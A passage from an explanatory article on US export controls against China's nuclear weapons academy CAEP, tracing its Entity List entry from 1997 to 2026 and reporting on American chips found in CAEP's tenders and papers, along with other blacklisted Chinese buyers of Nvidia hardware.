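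The comparison overstates the power of linked desktops, because MTOPS is a theoretical maximum and they fall well short of it on problems that make the processors exchange data constantly. Cochran also replied that the GAO had found that only the United States and Japan made computers above 3,500 MTOPS, and Reinsch conceded that he could not make a convincing case against this. In 1997, then, a finished machine of 4,400 MTOPS was still hard to get elsewhere, but the parts for a cruder substitute were readily available. The gap was also closing quickly, and the industry expected a single processor to reach 2,615 MTOPS by 2000.

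Wallerstein's own evidence makes the listing look less important for supercomputers. The Defense Department had studied its own uses of computers and found one group of applications at around 10,000 MTOPS and another above 20,000. Machines that fast already needed a licence for any buyer in China. CAEP's listing made a difference for slower computers, which Wallerstein thought had become "commodities". He was probably too relaxed about this, given the Energy Department's findings of June 1998.

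Reinsch was more hopeful about the other goods a weapons programme needs. He believed that the United States controlled special steels, electronics and nuclear materials "very effectively". His main objection to stricter computer controls was that they would harm American manufacturers, who relied on exports. That objection hardly applied to CAEP, since losing one customer in Sichuan would cost the manufacturers very little, so even a modest delay could justify the listing.

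The length of the delay depended partly on other countries, because the list applied only to items under American jurisdiction. Japan could build the larger computer in the example. Russia was already working with CAEP. A CAEP vice president told Hecker in 1994 that the academy was collaborating with Russian weapons institutes, including on fusion research that used explosives to generate pulses of power. That November, according to FAS, Russia's nuclear ministry signed a cooperation agreement with CAEP. Wallerstein wanted the United States to keep the option of acting alone while it persuaded other countries to join in, but no other government had to adopt the American list.

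## Changes to the listing and US chips that still reached CAEP, 1998 to 2026

The Commerce Department first amended CAEP's entry on 14 May 2001, in a rule that was mainly about missiles. The Bureau of Export Administration added twelve Chinese organisations to the list that day, among them Beihang University in Beijing and two units of the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology. Its only change to CAEP's entry was to add "902 Institute" as another name for the Southwest Institute of Nuclear Physics and Chemistry, so an exporter with an order in that name could now find the institute on the list. The entry gave no numbers for CAEP's other numbered units, such as the Institute 905 that FAS describes.

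Under the 2001 text, officials were to judge applications to export to CAEP on a "case-by-case basis", with no further criteria. For eleven of the twelve newcomers, they had to refuse an application if they found that the export would make a material contribution to missile proliferation. The written test was therefore firmer for a university with links to missile work than for CAEP, which designed China's nuclear warheads.

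Commerce amended the CAEP entry four more times between December 2010 and September 2012. Probably as a result, the entry in early 2020 listed the institutes as "aliases" of the academy and included a postal address, a "901 Institute" at a P.O. box in Chengdu, neither of which was in the 2001 text. The institutes listed, the scope of the licence requirement and the case-by-case policy had not changed.

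### The presumption of denial

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, a rule of 5 June 2020, made a much larger change by replacing case-by-case review with a "presumption of denial". Officials now start from refusal, though an applicant can in principle still persuade them to grant a licence. In The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA*, Kevin Wolf, a trade lawyer and former Commerce official, describes how the policy treats American goods for listed universities: "if it's a toothbrush or server — license required, license denied."

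The End-User Review Committee made the decision. Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury sit on the committee and decide who goes on the list. They can add a name by majority vote, as the agencies could under the 1996 procedure, but changing an existing entry requires unanimity. The departments must therefore have all agreed to tighten CAEP's entry.

The new policy probably made little difference to applications to sell powerful computers, which officials already had good reason to refuse. It mattered more for harmless goods, which they might previously have approved. It had no effect on sales made without a license application.

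The rule also added three addresses to the entry: 64 Mianshan Road in Mianyang, and 6 Huayuan Road and 1 Fenghao East Road in Beijing. An exporter can check an order against these addresses even when the name on it is unfamiliar.

### Ten affiliates

On the same day, BIS listed ten organisations that it described as "owned by, operated by, or directly affiliated with" CAEP. It required a licence to supply them with any item subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial and no licence exceptions.

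| Type | Organisation | Gives 64 Mianshan Road as an address |
|---|---|---|
| Research centres | Beijing Computational Science Research Center | No |
| | Center for High Pressure Science and Technology Advanced Research (HPSTAR) | No |
| | Peac Institute of Multiscale Science | No |
| Optics and lasers | Chengdu Fine Optical Engineering Research Center | No |
| | Skyeye Laser Technology | No |
| Trading companies | China Jiuyuan Trading Corporation | Yes |
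| | Sichuan Dingcheng Material Trade | Yes |
| | Sichuan Zhonghe Import and Export Trade | No |
| Electronics and technology companies | Beijing Jincheng Huanyu Electronics | Yes |
| | Sichuan Haitian New Technology Group | Yes |

Four of the ten share CAEP's address at 64 Mianshan Road, and two of those, Sichuan Dingcheng and Sichuan Haitian, have no other address. China Jiuyuan has seven addresses, including all three that BIS had just added for CAEP. It shares one of its Chengdu addresses with Sichuan Zhonghe and another with Beijing Jincheng Huanyu. The trading and electronics companies look like a single purchasing network, and before June 2020 an American supplier could have filled an order from any of them without finding that company's name on the list.

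BIS gave a reason this time, which it had not done when it listed CAEP in 1997. It said the ten had procured US-origin items for activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests, but did not say what they had bought or when. Still, this was an official finding that organisations belonging to CAEP or close to it had obtained American goods despite CAEP's listing.

A list of names goes out of date when new organisations are founded, as happened with HPSTAR. According to *Containment Breach*, a House Select Committee on China report on research ties between the US Energy Department and China, CAEP founded the centre in 2012 to make better use of foreign scientific talent. Its official language is English, and its English website does not mention CAEP. The 1997 entry could not have named the centre, and BIS did not name it until 2020.

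American scientists continued to work with CAEP after 2020. The committee found at least 24 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Energy Department support and involved CAEP or its affiliates, in fields such as nuclear materials and high-energy-density physics. These were a small part of the roughly 4,350 papers with Chinese partners that it counted. The committee conceded that the scale of the support is hard to judge, because acknowledgements often cite a national laboratory's general contract. The Entity List does not forbid Americans to write papers with a listed organisation, although they may need a licence to send it equipment, software or technology. The committee criticised the Energy Department for not prohibiting such work itself.

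### American chips in CAEP's tenders and papers

The most detailed public evidence of US chips inside CAEP comes from a Wall Street Journal article, *China’s Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban* (Lin and Strumpf, 2023). Lin and Strumpf searched CAEP's procurement records, which show what it ordered, and its published research, which often names the hardware used for a calculation.

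According to the procurement records, CAEP bought American-designed chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years, a period that began roughly when BIS introduced the presumption of denial. It bought the chips, whose makers included Intel and Nvidia, from resellers in China, mostly small companies. Some came inside complete computing systems. One tender, in November 2020, was for systems with 60 Intel processors and 49 Nvidia chips, including four V100s, a high-end model for analysing large volumes of data. Many of the purchases were for a laboratory that studies computational fluid dynamics, a broad field that includes modelling nuclear explosions.

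Most of the products were ordinary. Versions of the Intel Xeon Gold and Nvidia GeForce RTX chips were available on Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site, and CAEP bought nothing from the newest generation. But the chips were hard to replace, because most were made with 7- to 14-nanometre processes and China had difficulty mass-producing many of them.

The reporters found at least 34 research papers from the previous decade that mentioned American chips. Nuclear experts judged that the work in at least seven could be applied to maintaining a nuclear stockpile. Six dealt with inertial confinement fusion, in which powerful lasers set off small fusion reactions like those in a thermonuclear weapon. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who reviewed the papers, said that countries use such experiments to refine the computer codes they use to maintain their weapons without testing. The seventh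 concerned fluid dynamics and explosion mechanics.

Together, the two sets of documents are strong evidence that CAEP used American chips. A tender shows only what a buyer wanted, and an award does not prove delivery, but a scientist who reports running a calculation on an Intel Core i7-7800X and an Nvidia GeForce GTX 1080 Ti had access to those parts. The evidence that the chips improved Chinese warheads is much weaker, because fusion research also has civilian uses and the experts spoke only of possible applications. The count of 34 papers also does not show how much CAEP depended on American hardware, because it leaves out secret work and papers that name other chips.

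The article's one error about the listing is its report that officials added 17 aliases for CAEP in June 2020. The entry does have 17 aliases, but 16 date from 1997 and the other is evidently the 902 Institute.

### The replies

Nvidia told the reporters that the chips in CAEP's research were general-purpose graphics products found in personal computers, and that no company could track where millions of PCs end up. Intel said it complied with the export rules and its distributors and customers had to do the same. CAEP did not reply.

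The article also names the American company Cadence Design Systems, because CAEP sought bidders in September 2022 to service circuit boards that Cadence had designed. Cadence said it followed the rules on listed parties.

BIS put the responsibility on the companies in the supply chain, but admitted that seeing who finally receives a mass-market product "is a large undertaking". Wolf called the restrictions "insanely difficult to enforce" on transactions overseas. Ian Stewart, a non-proliferation specialist who had also reviewed the papers, wanted to stop distributors from selling such technology to unknown end-users. That would close the gap the Journal had found, but it is hard to see how it would work for graphics cards sold on a shopping site.

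Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, treated the report as evidence against the government. In the committee's *McCaul on Reports China’s Top Nuclear Weapons Lab Used Restricted American Tech*, he linked the report to an Air Force general's warning of war with China within two years. The committee was already scrutinising BIS.

### Were the purchases illegal?

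Lin and Strumpf describe CAEP as circumventing the export restrictions, which is probably true for some of the chips but not necessarily all. A processor made in the United States stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes, so a Chinese reseller needs a licence to pass it on to CAEP. A chip that an American company designs but has made abroad may fall outside the rules, as Lin and Strumpf acknowledge.

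According to The Wire China, a company in China can legally sell an Nvidia product to a listed university if the product comes from outside the United States, falls below certain technical thresholds and does not contain too many export-controlled inputs. Analysts at Georgetown University estimated in 2023 that at least 27 Nvidia products needed no licence for sale in China. CAEP's entry, as BIS amended it in June 2020, covers items subject to the EAR and has no extra clause for foreign-made chips. Under that text, a consumer graphics card made in Asia could have reached CAEP legally.

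Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to any buyer in China, so CAEP's listing adds least to the controls on those chips, as it did for the fastest computers in 1997. The listing matters most for common products, but these are the hardest to trace, and it does not cover some of them.

### The suspended affiliates rule

In September 2025, BIS tried to address unlisted subsidiaries with an interim rule that extended its controls to affiliates of certain listed parties. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) calls it the "50% Affiliates Rule", after its ownership threshold. Under the rule, a new trading company at least half owned by CAEP would be subject to the controls without its own entry on the list.

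The rule is not in force. BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025, and the agency's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. In the meantime, BIS has to find and name each affiliate, as it did with the ten in 2020.

Even if the rule were in force, it would not cover organisations that CAEP runs or works with but does not own, or the independent resellers that supplied the chips in the Journal's investigation. Those resellers could still breach the existing rules by selling to CAEP.

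### Other blacklisted buyers in 2026

Two reports suggest that CAEP's way of buying was common. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises a study of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Nvidia's A100, which the United States barred from China in October 2022, appears in 177 of them. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) reports that some of the units seeking chips work on nuclear explosive simulations, but does not name them. It adds that the records show suppliers agreeing to deliver the chips but do not confirm delivery. Nvidia responded that the numbers were small and that China had more than enough chips of its own for military use.

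The study also found that the controls made buying harder. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military computing laboratory, had to abandon some tenders and reissue them in another form. The United States put the institute on the Entity List in 2019, but its difficulties seem to have grown after the chip controls of 2022 and 2023. This suggests that the listing alone hindered it less than the controls on chips. John Costello, who wrote the study, thought the military needed about a year to adapt.

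Two cases came to light in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports an October purchase of the H200, a powerful AI chip that Washington now lets Nvidia sell to licensed Chinese customers. The other buyer was the national supercomputing centre in Jinan, which has been on the Entity List since 2021. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports a June procurement notice for Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark desktop computers. The order was worth only about $22,000. The notice does not give quantities or show whether the cards were the standard model, which needs a licence for China, or a version Nvidia makes for the Chinese market.

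Middlemen outside China may also help supply restricted chips. Radio Free Asia mentions suspicions that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, helped Chinese clients obtain them.

A laboratory can also use American chips without buying any, by renting computing time. WireScreen describes a contract worth 20 million yuan under which a branch of the Chinese army rents time from a commercial company. The chips stay in the company's data centre, and the army sends its calculations there. Lin and Strumpf report that in 2017 researchers at CAEP's Beijing institute wrote about the key role of Intel chips in Tianhe-2, a shared Chinese supercomputer. BIS says researchers used Tianhe-2 for calculations related to nuclear explosions.
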